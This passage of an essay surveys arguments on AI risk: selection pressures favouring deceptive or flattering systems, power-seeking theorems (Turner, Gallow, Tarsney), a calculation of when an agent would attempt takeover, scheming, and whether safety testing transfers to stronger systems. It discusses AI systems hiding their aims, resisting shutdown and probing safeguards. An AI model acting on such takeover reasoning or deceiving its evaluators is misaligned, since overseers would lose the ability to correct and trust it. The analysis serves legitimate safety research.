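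A market has no single breeder, and competition can produce results that nobody chose. Boudry and Friederich answer that flying and nuclear power became safer despite commercial competition. For example, the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But airline passengers care about safety because their own lives are at risk. A company whose AI agent quietly defrauds other people may profit from it, so customers will not necessarily select against the fraud. Regulation and liability laws can change that, and Boudry and Friederich's reassurance depends partly on them.

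They acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate than a reactor, because it has so many uses and its workings are obscure. But they argue that people can direct selection without understanding those workings, since farmers bred plants successfully for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. The farmers also had accidents, such as new varieties of potato that turned out to be poisonous.

### Escaped copies and fallible judges

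The comparison with dogs fails if AI systems begin to copy themselves without permission. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestic animals going feral. The systems would then compete for computing time and money, and those best at getting them would leave the most copies. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be very dangerous. Natural selection would still require inherited variation, which most computer viruses lack because they copy themselves without changing. A very intelligent system might also plan its own changes, in which case selection would not be blind even if people had lost control.

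Human choice offers less protection when people judge AI systems by appearances. Hendrycks notes that human raters can reward only what they *think* is true, so a system can do well by telling them what they expect to hear. Another worry is that a selfish system would understand how people were selecting it and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that this worry is close to circular, because a system that hides selfish motives must already have them. They add that a Darwinian process would require selfishness to grow over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

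Selection can produce deception without any motive to deceive, so this reply works only against deliberate pretence. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and many of those birds throw out eggs that look wrong. The better imitations survive, so the hosts have in effect bred cuckoos whose eggs are harder to recognise. People who reject every AI system with a visible fault may likewise be left with systems whose faults are hard to see. A tendency to flatter users would survive this selection too, so the hidden faults need not include a desire for power.

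### Harris on AI systems that design their successors

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, examines what might happen if AI systems designed the next generation and people decided only which designs received computing power. Harris models the possible programs as an endlessly branching tree in which no program appears twice. Each program has certain probabilities of designing various successors, and its fitness is the amount of computing power people give to its descendants.

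Harris proves that fitness need not rise in such a population. In the simplest counterexample, each program designs a single successor that is worse than itself. A program's long-run success also depends on how fast its descendants multiply. If program A triples its numbers once but its descendants only replace themselves, while program B and all its descendants double every generation, B's line has four members by the second generation and A's has three. Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a program's line its lineage exponent.

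Fitness rises to its highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only more copies of itself. Locked copies preserve a good design even if its other successors are worse, and the best designs eventually outgrow the rest. But even when average fitness is high, a single rare program might cause a disaster.

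Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts, real capability and skill at deceiving human evaluators, which programs inherit independently. Under the same conditions, the population ends up with the highest attainable level of both. For example, if capability can contribute 10 and deception 3, an honest lineage grows by a factor of 10 per generation and a deceptive one by a factor of 13. After twenty generations the deceptive lineage is about 190 times as large, even though people control the computing power throughout.

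The result depends heavily on assuming that deception always benefits an AI system. In Harris's model, deception never makes a system less capable, and people do not change their methods when they discover it. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems. It still shows that controlling reproduction is not enough if people reward the wrong thing. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement, which might remove the advantage of deceiving people. Systems could still exploit flaws in the tests, as OpenAI's boat-racing program did when it circled to collect points instead of finishing the race.

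### Lo and Zhao on when helping people pays

Whether selection could make AI systems helpful is a separate question. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) among researchers who consider whether humans and AI are entering a new evolutionary relationship, or even a "major transition". Biologists use this term for events such as the origin of multicellular life. The cells in an animal's body cooperate largely because most of them can pass on their genes only through the body's eggs or sperm. Humans and AI systems do not reproduce together, so something else would have to make cooperation worthwhile.

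Butler thought that machines would treat people well because they depended on them. Lo and Zhao of MIT test this with a model in which an AI system can spend all its resources on copying itself or use a fraction *c* of those resources to help people. In each generation, a shared failure, such as one in their hardware or energy supply, hits all the systems with probability *p*. People then restore some copies and may prefer those that helped them.

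In this model, helping spreads only if people reward the helpful systems specifically. Dependence on people is not enough, because if helpful AI makes humanity richer, and a richer humanity supports more AI, the unhelpful systems gain just as much without giving anything up. If the extra reward in normal times is at least as large as what a system gives up by helping, selection favours systems that always help.

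If the reward is smaller, helping can still spread as a form of insurance. A family of AI systems that never helps grows fastest in normal times but may lose almost everything in a shared failure. When people offer only restoration, and can tell perfectly which systems helped, the most successful family is one in which

share of copies that help = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × (AI's own capacity for restoration / human capacity for restoration)

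with anything below zero counting as zero and anything above one as one.

Suppose a failure happens in 2 per cent of generations and helping uses 10 per cent of a system's resources. If only people can restore the systems, 20 per cent of copies will help. If the systems' capacity to restore themselves is a tenth of people's, about 10 per cent will help, and if it is slightly over a fifth, none will. Helping also depends on how well people distinguish helpers from other systems. Even if the systems cannot restore themselves at all, helping survives only if people restore more than about 86 per cent of the helpers and fewer than about 14 per cent of the others.

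These conditions may not last. As AI systems multiply, people can do less to restore each one, and systems that can repair themselves well enough may stop helping altogether. Checking which systems are helpful also takes effort, and people who never check may still benefit from others' checking. Lo and Zhao add that some helping may persist, but not enough for humanity to survive. Strict penalties may not solve the problem, because when evaluators make mistakes, systems may gain more from appearing to comply than from complying.

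The less hopeful results depend partly on the assumption that helping brings little or no reward in normal times. At present, customers pay for AI systems that are useful to them, so it is more plausible that the reward for helping would outweigh its disadvantages. But what customers pay for is not always good for everyone else. The insurance effect also requires the copies in a family to act independently, so that some help while others do not. If all the copies did the same thing in each generation, a family would gain nothing by mixing helping with not helping, and selection would normally favour a family that always helped or one that never did.

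### Where selection is a shared mechanism

Norton asks for a fact true of both cases, and one is easy to find here. If copies resemble their originals and some variants spread faster, those variants become more common, other things being equal. This is as true of AI agents as of finches, so the term "selection" applies literally to both. But it implies only that traits that help a system spread will tend to become more common.

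The prediction that AI systems will be selfish in the way that wild animals are depends on selfishness helping AI systems spread, as it helps those animals. A lion leaves more descendants if it takes food and mates for itself, and male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals. An AI system now leaves more copies mainly if people find it useful, or think they do. As long as that is so, wild animals illustrate the prediction but don't support it, and dogs are a better comparison. Where people judge AI systems by appearances, selection gives us reason to expect flattery and hidden faults, but no reason to expect an attempt to take control.

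This would change if AI systems could earn money, rent computers and start new copies without anyone's approval, and if differences in how well they did this passed to their copies. The ability to acquire resources and avoid shutdown would then directly help a system spread, as similar abilities do for wild animals. Selection would still take many generations to produce these traits from nothing, but an AI system could have them much sooner if it worked out that resources and survival were useful for its goals.

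## Whether capable systems would seek power

To show why even a system with a harmless goal might seek power, Bostrom imagined a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It would have reason to acquire more computers, so that it could calculate more digits, and to stop people from switching it off or taking the computers back. Russell makes the same point about a household robot, which can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. Advocates of this premise usually rely on reasoning about goals and means rather than on cases from nature or history, so a critic has to find a gap in that reasoning.

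### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom's 2012 list of means that would serve most goals includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later writers, including Carlsmith, grouped most of these together as power.

Thorstad points out that Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence moves from the first claim below to the second, and that the argument for catastrophe needs the third as well:

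1. Power would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

He illustrates the gaps with money. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. So neither the usefulness of money nor the fact that people work for it shows that they will do anything to get it. Similarly, very few people seek total control over humanity, and most would find the prospect unappealing even if they were sure to succeed.

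Pursuing something useful also has drawbacks, such as the time it takes. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Similarly, an AI that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stockpile resources first, because that would delay the milk.

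A common reply is that seeking power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that this assumes something about its desires, since a drawback is something an agent does not want, and the orthogonality thesis leaves those desires open. This answer is only partly convincing, because delay and the risk of failure are drawbacks for almost any goal, and greater ability reduces both. If a person could rob a bank instantly and without risk, only their scruples would stop them. As AI systems become more capable, whether they seek power will depend more on whether they have scruples and how strong these are.

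Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the claim that power would help an AI achieve its goals needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that the accounts philosophers have offered do not support the frightening conclusions. On one account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more probable. A coffee robot that seized a power station might raise its chance of delivering the coffee from 99.9 to 99.91 per cent. Seizing the station would then promote its goal, but only an agent that cared about nothing else, and lost no time by it, would do so.

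Thorstad describes two ways a system's aversion to disempowering people might be too weak. It might give the harm far less weight than it should, or it might value something else so much that achievable amounts of it outweigh the harm. For example, an AI might count human disempowerment as a loss of a million points and each paperclip as a gain of one. That loss would deter it from disempowering people while it could make only thousands of paperclips, but not once it could make trillions.

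Thorstad doubts that such extreme errors are likely. He told GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, as the machine does in Russell's example. It answered that it would not, and explained why doing so would be wrong. The test shows that a system trained on human writing need not take an instruction as literally as Russell's machine does. But it is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do with a real opportunity, because a system can state a moral reason without that reason affecting what it does.

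### Turner's theorem

Informal arguments of this kind left many people unconvinced, and some researchers looked for proofs. The best-known is by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a finite set of *states*. At each step the agent takes an action, which moves it to another state or keeps it where it is, and it receives a *reward* that depends on the state. Later rewards count for less, according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1:

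total = reward now + γ × reward after one step + γ² × reward after two steps + …

An agent with γ close to 1 is patient. A *policy* specifies what to do in each state, and an optimal policy yields the highest possible total.

Turner and colleagues define *power* as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they take many possible reward functions and ask how well an optimal agent would do, on average, from a given state:

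power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best possible total from that state − reward in that state)

The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as the agent gives more weight to future rewards.

For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for ever or enter a corridor that leads to two rooms. Once it enters a room, it stays there for ever. The reward in each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Shutting down gives the agent a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. Entering the corridor gives it more power, 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers, because the agent can choose the better room.

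A very patient agent will spend almost all its time in its final state, so it chooses whichever of the three has the highest reward. If the three rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so staying on is best two times in three. With 99 rooms instead of two, staying on would be best 99 times in a hundred. Patience matters because an agent that cared only about the next step would compare being off with being in the corridor, and would shut down half the time.

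Nobody chooses an AI system's rewards by drawing random numbers, but the theorem does not require this. Take any three different rewards, such as 3, 2 and 1, and consider all the ways of assigning them to the three final states:

| Off | Room A | Room B | Best for a patient agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
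| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six rows. The general theorem applies to two choices that lead to separate sets of final states. If one set contains a relabelled copy of the other, then for any reward function, at least as many of its relabellings favour the choice that leads to the larger set. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes within reach. A patient agent would therefore avoid dying immediately under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

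An agent does not always do best by seeking power. Turner and colleagues give a case in which one choice leads to more power than another, 3/4 against 2/3, but is best only one time in three. One layout that produces these figures has two doors. The first opens into a room, where the agent can stay or walk on to a corridor with two more rooms. The second opens straight into the corridor. The first door keeps more options open, but an agent whose favourite room is off the corridor gets there sooner through the second.

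Turner and colleagues' theorem concerns optimal agents in finite worlds that the agents can observe completely, and they say it does not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. They acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, so some of the relabellings are more likely than others. They conjecture, but don't prove, that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

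Later work relaxed the requirement that the agent be optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a related result by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, which covers any decision-maker that someone could redirect from one goal to another within a family by changing its settings. But it says that whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as a drawback is an open question, and that Turner himself has warned against assuming that trained systems try to maximise reward.

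### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad first objects that the theorem supports the wrong premise. It gives some reason to think that an AI system already trying to disempower humanity would resist being switched off, but the argument needs a reason to expect a system to try to disempower humanity in the first place. In the theorem's sense, an agent seeks power whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, and those goals could be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

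An advocate can fairly answer that a system that refuses to shut down is already dangerous, since people rely on being able to correct their mistakes. But this doesn't show that the refusal would lead to catastrophe. A system might avoid shutdown by making itself useful, hiding a copy or ignoring a command, none of which requires control over everyone. Its resistance would grow into human disempowerment only if people kept trying to shut it down and kept failing.

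Thorstad next asks what would happen if developers replaced the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it would do something harmless, such as count sheep. In the example above, if Dreamland has 98 states, a patient agent with random rewards will choose it over rooms A and B 98% of the time. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, developers can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If instead a sophisticated agent would see that the 98 states are much the same, the number of states does not predict what it will do, and we can't conclude that it will avoid shutdown merely because shutdown is a single state.

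The best reply is to stop counting states and explain why a running system would want to keep running. To an AI that wants paperclips, counting sheep is no better than being off, because neither produces paperclips. It avoids both because it can affect what it cares about by working in the world. This is Bostrom's original argument, which Dreamland does not refute. But it applies only to agents that care about something outside themselves and could still improve it, whereas the theorem seemed to apply to almost any agent.

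Thorstad's last objection is that relabelling an agent's rewards doesn't show how the actual agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if the two values were swapped, but he could not easily have ended up with them that way round. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, most relabellings would lead him to commit a crime, but he is no more dangerous than before. Similarly, most relabellings of a safe system's rewards may make it unsafe, but this matters only if its training could easily have produced one of them.

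This seems right, and it limits what the theorem can show on its own. Thorstad's upbringing and character explain why he would not rob the old lady. For an AI system, the explanation would have to come from its training. There is better evidence that training can produce the wrong goals than there is about how wrong those goals will be.

### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

Gallow concedes a lot to the advocates by imagining a superintelligence, Sia, who acts rationally and whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He then asks whether we could predict anything about her choices. If she faces a single choice between two acts, we can't, because her desires are equally likely to favour either, no matter how useful one act would be to a person.

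Gallow does find some weaker tendencies. One is that Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected value of an act with many possible results averages over all of them, so it is seldom extremely high or low. An act with a predictable result more often has an extreme value, and so is more often the best choice. In his example with three acts, the one that leaves least to chance is best about 38 per cent of the time, and the one that leaves most to chance about 29 per cent. But killing everyone would not necessarily leave less to chance, since the result might depend on how people fought back.

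In many cases, Sia is also more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her choose the first prize. Keeping them gives her the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives her only one possible outcome. If the values of the three outcomes are independent draws from one continuous distribution, keeping her desires is the better choice two times in three, for the same reason that the agent in the earlier example usually stays on.

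Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute even this. They argue that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to take the means to anything it wants. This argument may work for an agent that loses interest in a goal, but it works less well for one that learns today that its developers will change its goal tomorrow, because that agent still has the goal when it decides whether to let them.

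Finally, Gallow finds that Sia tends to choose acts that give her more choices later. This is close to Turner's result, but Gallow shows that it is different from wanting to survive. Suppose she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives the round, she faces the same choice again. If the game allows up to ten rounds, she has eleven plans, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger. If each plan is equally likely to be her favourite, she will probably start by risking her life. Gallow adds that a world without people might offer her fewer choices, since other people often force us to make decisions.

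He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. He concludes that these tendencies may give us some reason to worry, but don't by themselves support Bostrom's suggestion that existential catastrophe is the default outcome.

Gallow's result depends heavily on his definition of random desires, which gives every possible way the world could be its own independent value. For almost all the desires in his model, a world with a million paperclips and a world with a million and one are as unrelated in value as any other two worlds. Hardly anyone would call such a desire a goal. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia Yudkowsky helped found, considers what would serve most *compactly describable* goals, such as making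 paperclips or diamonds. Energy and factories would help with both. This version of the thesis is more sensible, and Gallow's model does not refute it. But "bring the milk as soon as possible" is also a compact description, so advocates still need evidence that AI systems will have goals that keep requiring more resources.

### Tarsney's partial defence

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) responds to earlier versions of papers by Gallow and Thorstad, including Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney thinks they have found real weaknesses in the arguments that capable agents would seek power, but that the idea contains some truth. He models an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events towards a final outcome. Each plan gives the agent a *lottery*, a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes, and it chooses the lottery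 with the highest expected utility. In this model, a position gives an agent more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries.

If one position offers every lottery over outcomes that a second does, plus some extra ones, an agent with randomly chosen utilities is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position lets the agent improve on every lottery in the second, whatever the agent prefers, the agent is practically certain to choose the first. Enough extra money or computing power might have roughly this effect. Survival usually fits this account too, because a running system could normally do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it.

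That last step depends on an idealisation. If the system has received an order to shut down, refusing and then doing nothing differs from obeying, and an AI that cares about obedience would care about the difference. Tarsney accepts that an agent could dislike seeking power for its own sake. He argues that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we have no more reason to expect this dislike than a liking for power. But developers do know something about their systems' preferences, because they train the systems to follow instructions.

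Gallow had objected that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial, since any ability is worth having if it requires no sacrifice, even the ability to dance the Macarena. Tarsney replies that his results imply more than this, because an agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will accept some sacrifice or risk to reach it.

The main limit on Tarsney's results is that real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and he proves that no general ranking by power can predict which choice a random agent is more likely to make. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. Which position it prefers depends on how easily it is satisfied:

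| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

This difficulty largely disappears for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. Absolute power is the best possible position for an agent that cares only about outcomes, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney expects such power to tempt most of these agents unless they can already expect to do very well without it or the drawbacks of seeking it are very large.

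A simple calculation shows how much these exceptions matter. Let the agent's best outcome be worth 1, let *u* be what it expects if it leaves people in control, and let *f* be what it expects after a failed attempt to take over. It will try if its chance of success is greater than

(*u* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

If *f* is 0.2 and the agent expects only 0.3 under human control, it will try to take over whenever its chance of success is above 12.5 per cent. If it expects 0.9, the chance has to be above 87.5 per cent. A system whose goals are nearly the ones its developers intended will often be in the second case, because a world that people run already gives it most of what it wants. A dislike of taking over would raise the threshold further. Growing ability is still a concern, because a system that was certain to succeed and had no such dislike would try even for a small gain.

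One agent can gain power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested. Each friend then has absolute power over the order without taking power from the others. The same does not hold for agents that want different things and will not give way. To gain near-absolute power over matters people care about, an AI system would therefore probably have to disempower them.

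### How typical a trained agent has to be

Trained systems are not random draws from all possible agents, as the critics point out, but the risk does not require most of them to seek power. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. A much smaller chance per agent could also matter if people built many of them. If each of 100 systems independently had a 1 per cent chance of trying to take over, the chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

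A system that tried might still fail, because the 99 others might help people stop it. The systems might also be copies of one model, in which case their goals would be far from independent. The chance that any of them would try could then be close to 1 per cent, but if one did, the others might join it.

The reply shows that a modest probability is enough to cause concern, so the danger can't be dismissed just because most AI systems will be harmless. But the 1 per cent figure still needs to be justified, because a critic may think the probability is one in a million. To settle that disagreement, we need to know how often training produces agents with long-term aims, weak scruples and much to gain from taking control.

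### Counting arguments

Many people try to fill this gap by counting goals. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* sets out the general argument that if a space contains far more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Applied to AI, the argument is that vastly more possible goals are bad for people than good for them, so a superintelligence will probably have a bad one.

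In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticise a version of the counting argument that Carlsmith discusses in a report on *scheming*. A scheming AI pretends to share its developers' aims while waiting for a chance to pursue its own. According to this version, a schemer could have many different final goals, each of which would give it a reason to behave well in training, whereas few goals are harmless. Belrose and Pope answer that a similar argument would prove that neural networks don't work. Of the ways a large network can fit its training examples, many more would fail on new examples than succeed, yet trained networks usually do well on new examples.

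Defenders can reply that researchers spent years finding methods that avoid this failure, and that anyone who predicted trouble before then would have been right. The new examples in such tests also usually resemble the training examples, while an opportunity to take control of the world would be unlike anything the system had encountered. These are good reasons not to treat the success of neural networks as proof that their goals will be good. But Belrose and Pope's example shows that we can't get a probability just by counting.

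The count also depends on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and we know nothing else about them. If every length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than 50 centimetres. If every volume is equally likely, only an eighth do, because a 50-centimetre cube has an eighth of the volume of a one-metre cube. We have no basis for choosing between these figures. The same problem arises in Dreamland, where dividing one harmless state into 98 changes the prediction without changing anything an agent is likely to care about.

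Even a correct count would be only half of the calculation:

odds of a bad goal = (number of bad goals / number of good goals) × (average chance of training producing a particular bad goal / average chance of it producing a particular good goal)

Suppose there are a million bad goals for every good one, but training is ten million times as likely to produce a given good goal as a given bad one. The probability of a bad goal is then about 9 per cent. A four-digit lock has 9,999 wrong combinations and one right one, but its owner opens it nearly every time. Reporting only the ratio of bad goals to good ones assumes that developers are like strangers guessing the combination.

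Counting goals matters when training does not distinguish between them, as with reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand edge in CoinRun. In a 2023 paper on power-seeking, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and asked what the agent would do in a new situation where it could avoid shutdown. They proved that it would probably avoid shutdown, assuming that training in effect chooses at random among the goals that fit.

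This is a large improvement on counting all possible goals, because the argument takes training into account. But it still assumes that the choice among the remaining goals is random. Gradient descent might strongly favour some of these goals over others, perhaps because they are simpler or fit better with what a network has already learned from human writing. It might favour the intended goal, but it did not always do so in CoinRun.

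More varied training can narrow the choice, as it did there. Developers can include situations in which a system could gain money or access by breaking the rules, but they can't include a real opportunity to take over the world. A system that would never take such an opportunity could therefore earn the same reward throughout training as one that holds back only while it expects to fail.

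## Whether there is only one chance to get it right

The last step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument rests on the claim that developers can't test how an AI behaves when it has a real chance to take over the world. An AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction until it reaches a certain point, after which it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone. Developers have to make the system safe before that point, and their methods have to keep working after it, in conditions where nobody has tested them.

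The argument combines two claims, that nobody can undo the failure and that evidence from weaker systems does not carry over to one strong enough to defeat humanity. Either claim can be true without the other. A skydiver cannot recover from a parachute that fails to open, but the manufacturer can first test it by dropping weighted dummies under the same conditions. A drug that cures mice often fails in people, but doctors can stop the trial. Both claims must be true for people to face a single attempt with little evidence to guide them.

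### Losing only once

If an AI system kills everyone, nobody is left to correct the mistake, so it is hard to dispute that failure is irreversible. But that doesn't mean people get exactly one attempt. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a repeated game that humanity can lose only once. A company might make one superintelligence safe and then have to do the same for a smarter one the next year.

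Suppose each new generation brings a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, over ten generations, and about 64 per cent over fifty. But if developers learn enough from each generation to halve the risk of the next, the total stays below 4 per cent however many they build. The total risk therefore depends less on the number of attempts than on whether developers can learn from success with one system how to handle the next.

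### Whether tests on weaker systems carry over

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine testing a co-worker, Bob, as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of a country. Bob may behave well in the town because its people can still beat him up and refuse him the job. His good behavior there shows little about what he would do with an army. An AI that knows it cannot win is in a similar position. Yudkowsky and Soares add that having several superintelligences police one another would not avoid the problem, since that scheme would also have to work the first time.

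Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, answers in the *non-review* that there will be a long series of Bobs. They will start as interns and may later run a team, a town and a province, with real power to abuse at each stage. Disaster could come without warning only if all of them seemed perfectly helpful until they were given control of the world. Voters rely on similar evidence when they consider how a presidential candidate governed a state. Such a record is useful even though some people abuse power only once nobody can remove them.

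Developers could also trick an AI into believing it could take over, and train it to decline. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on systems dumb enough to be fooled. Carlsmith agrees in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that developers can't safely test the behaviour that matters most, but he expects a lot from studying how systems behave in situations that can be tested safely, and from tools that reveal what happens inside them. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he takes some comfort from how well current systems behave in unfamiliar situations, and thinks stronger ones might too.

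Yudkowsky and Soares also give an example from physics, in which aliens offer Earth great wealth for making an interstellar delivery but will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Earth's scientists know only Newton's mechanics, which has a long record of successful predictions but breaks down near the speed of light. Their only warnings are small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit.

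The error in Newton's formula for momentum grows with speed. At 17 kilometres a second, roughly the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, it is less than two parts in a billion. At a tenth of the speed of light it is half a per cent, which the scientists could easily measure, and at half the speed of light the true momentum is 15 per cent higher than the formula gives. If the scientists increased their speed in stages, they would discover the problem long before the delivery, so the example works only if they go straight from ordinary speeds to extreme ones. Testing Bob in stages might not reveal the problem, however, because he might hide his ambitions.

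### Space probes

In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler points out that engineers have only approximated the conditions in the Martian atmosphere until their spacecraft enters it. The supposed similarity between probes and AI is that both move out of their makers' reach and into conditions the makers could not fully reproduce.

One of his examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that the jolt of the unfolding legs triggered the landing sensors, so the software cut the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers could have found this fault on Earth. They had tested the legs, but with miswired sensors, and they did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring. The crash is therefore a better example of an error that could not be undone than of one that testing could not have caught.

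The main difference is that losing a probe leaves its builders alive. NASA's engineers corrected faults in the lander's design and used a closely related one for Phoenix, which landed safely in 2008. They also had a precise theory of how their machines would move. In 2012 a rocket-powered crane lowered the Curiosity rover onto Mars on the first attempt, although nobody could test the whole sequence on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed the first time, but only with the kind of understanding that AI developers lack. That is a fair point about AI today, and it makes how well developers understand AI more important than the comparison with probes.

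### Nuclear reactors

In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. If every generation of neutrons is slightly larger than the last, the power grows, and how fast it grows depends on how long a generation lasts. In ordinary operation, the reaction relies on a small fraction of neutrons that emerge seconds later, which gives operators time to respond. If the reaction can grow without those late neutrons, a generation may last only a ten-thousandth of a second. With growth of just 0.1 per cent per generation, the power would then rise by a factor of

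1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22,000

in one second if nothing intervened. A system that looks calm can therefore be very close to one that nobody can stop. AI would share this mechanism if self-improvement compounded, which nobody has yet established.

Physicists know where the dangerous threshold is in a reactor and can measure how close they are to it. AI developers have no comparable measurement. That makes AI riskier in one respect, but it also means that the sharp threshold in reactors is no evidence of one in AI. Unlike a reactor, an AI system could also behave safely during testing and differently afterwards.

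The Chernobyl disaster happened partly because people did not act in time on a test result that applied to the reactor. When operators pressed the emergency button in 1986, the graphite tips of the control rods briefly increased the reaction instead of stopping it. Engineers had noticed this effect three years earlier at Ignalina, a plant in Lithuania with reactors of the same type, but the designers had not fixed it.

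Barak complains that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss reactors and spacecraft that failed but never the many that worked. This omission matters if the failures are meant to show how often first attempts fail, since a list of failures can't give a rate, but it matters less if they only illustrate how a failure happens. Barak accepts that leaving out the successes would make sense if passing one threshold really meant there was no chance to try again.

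### Computer security

Ordinary testing finds the faults that ordinary use would trigger, but attackers look for the faults that such testing misses. From 2012 to 2014, OpenSSL, software that many websites used to encrypt messages, had a fault called Heartbleed. A visitor's computer could send the server a short message, state its length, and ask for it back. The server did not check the stated length. Normal software gave the right one, so nothing went wrong, but an attacker could send a single letter, claim that it was 64,000 letters long, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords.

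A capable AI with the wrong goals could search for gaps in its safeguards in the same way. Safeguards that had withstood many accidents might then fail against a single deliberate attempt. The main difference is that software companies know attackers exist, whereas an AI becomes an attacker only if its training has gone wrong. The comparison shows why a hostile AI would be hard to contain, but it doesn't show that developers will build one.

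Companies also repair their software after an attack. Barak notes that people use Microsoft Windows every day, even though nobody fully understands its tens of millions of lines of code and attackers still find flaws Microsoft didn't know about. This works because Microsoft can still fix Windows after an attack. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could still make corrections after an attack by a superintelligence.

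### Cars, aircraft and Microsoft

Barnett and colleagues instead compare AI to cars, planes and electricity, which engineers made much safer by using each version, observing what went wrong and correcting it. In 1954, two Comet airliners broke up in the air within three months. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank, repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure, and found that the metal cracked from fatigue. Manufacturers then built stronger aircraft. This method worked because each crash killed only some people, left evidence, and happened under the same conditions that later aircraft would meet.

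Barnett and colleagues argue that AI will allow the same process because power comes in degrees. People can't easily shut Microsoft down or control it as they would a simple tool, but it couldn't easily take over the world either. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, where the systems can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and people can learn from failures. Genetically enhanced humans might be able to defeat everyone else after many generations, but they would pass through this range too, and people would have time to notice problems and adjust.

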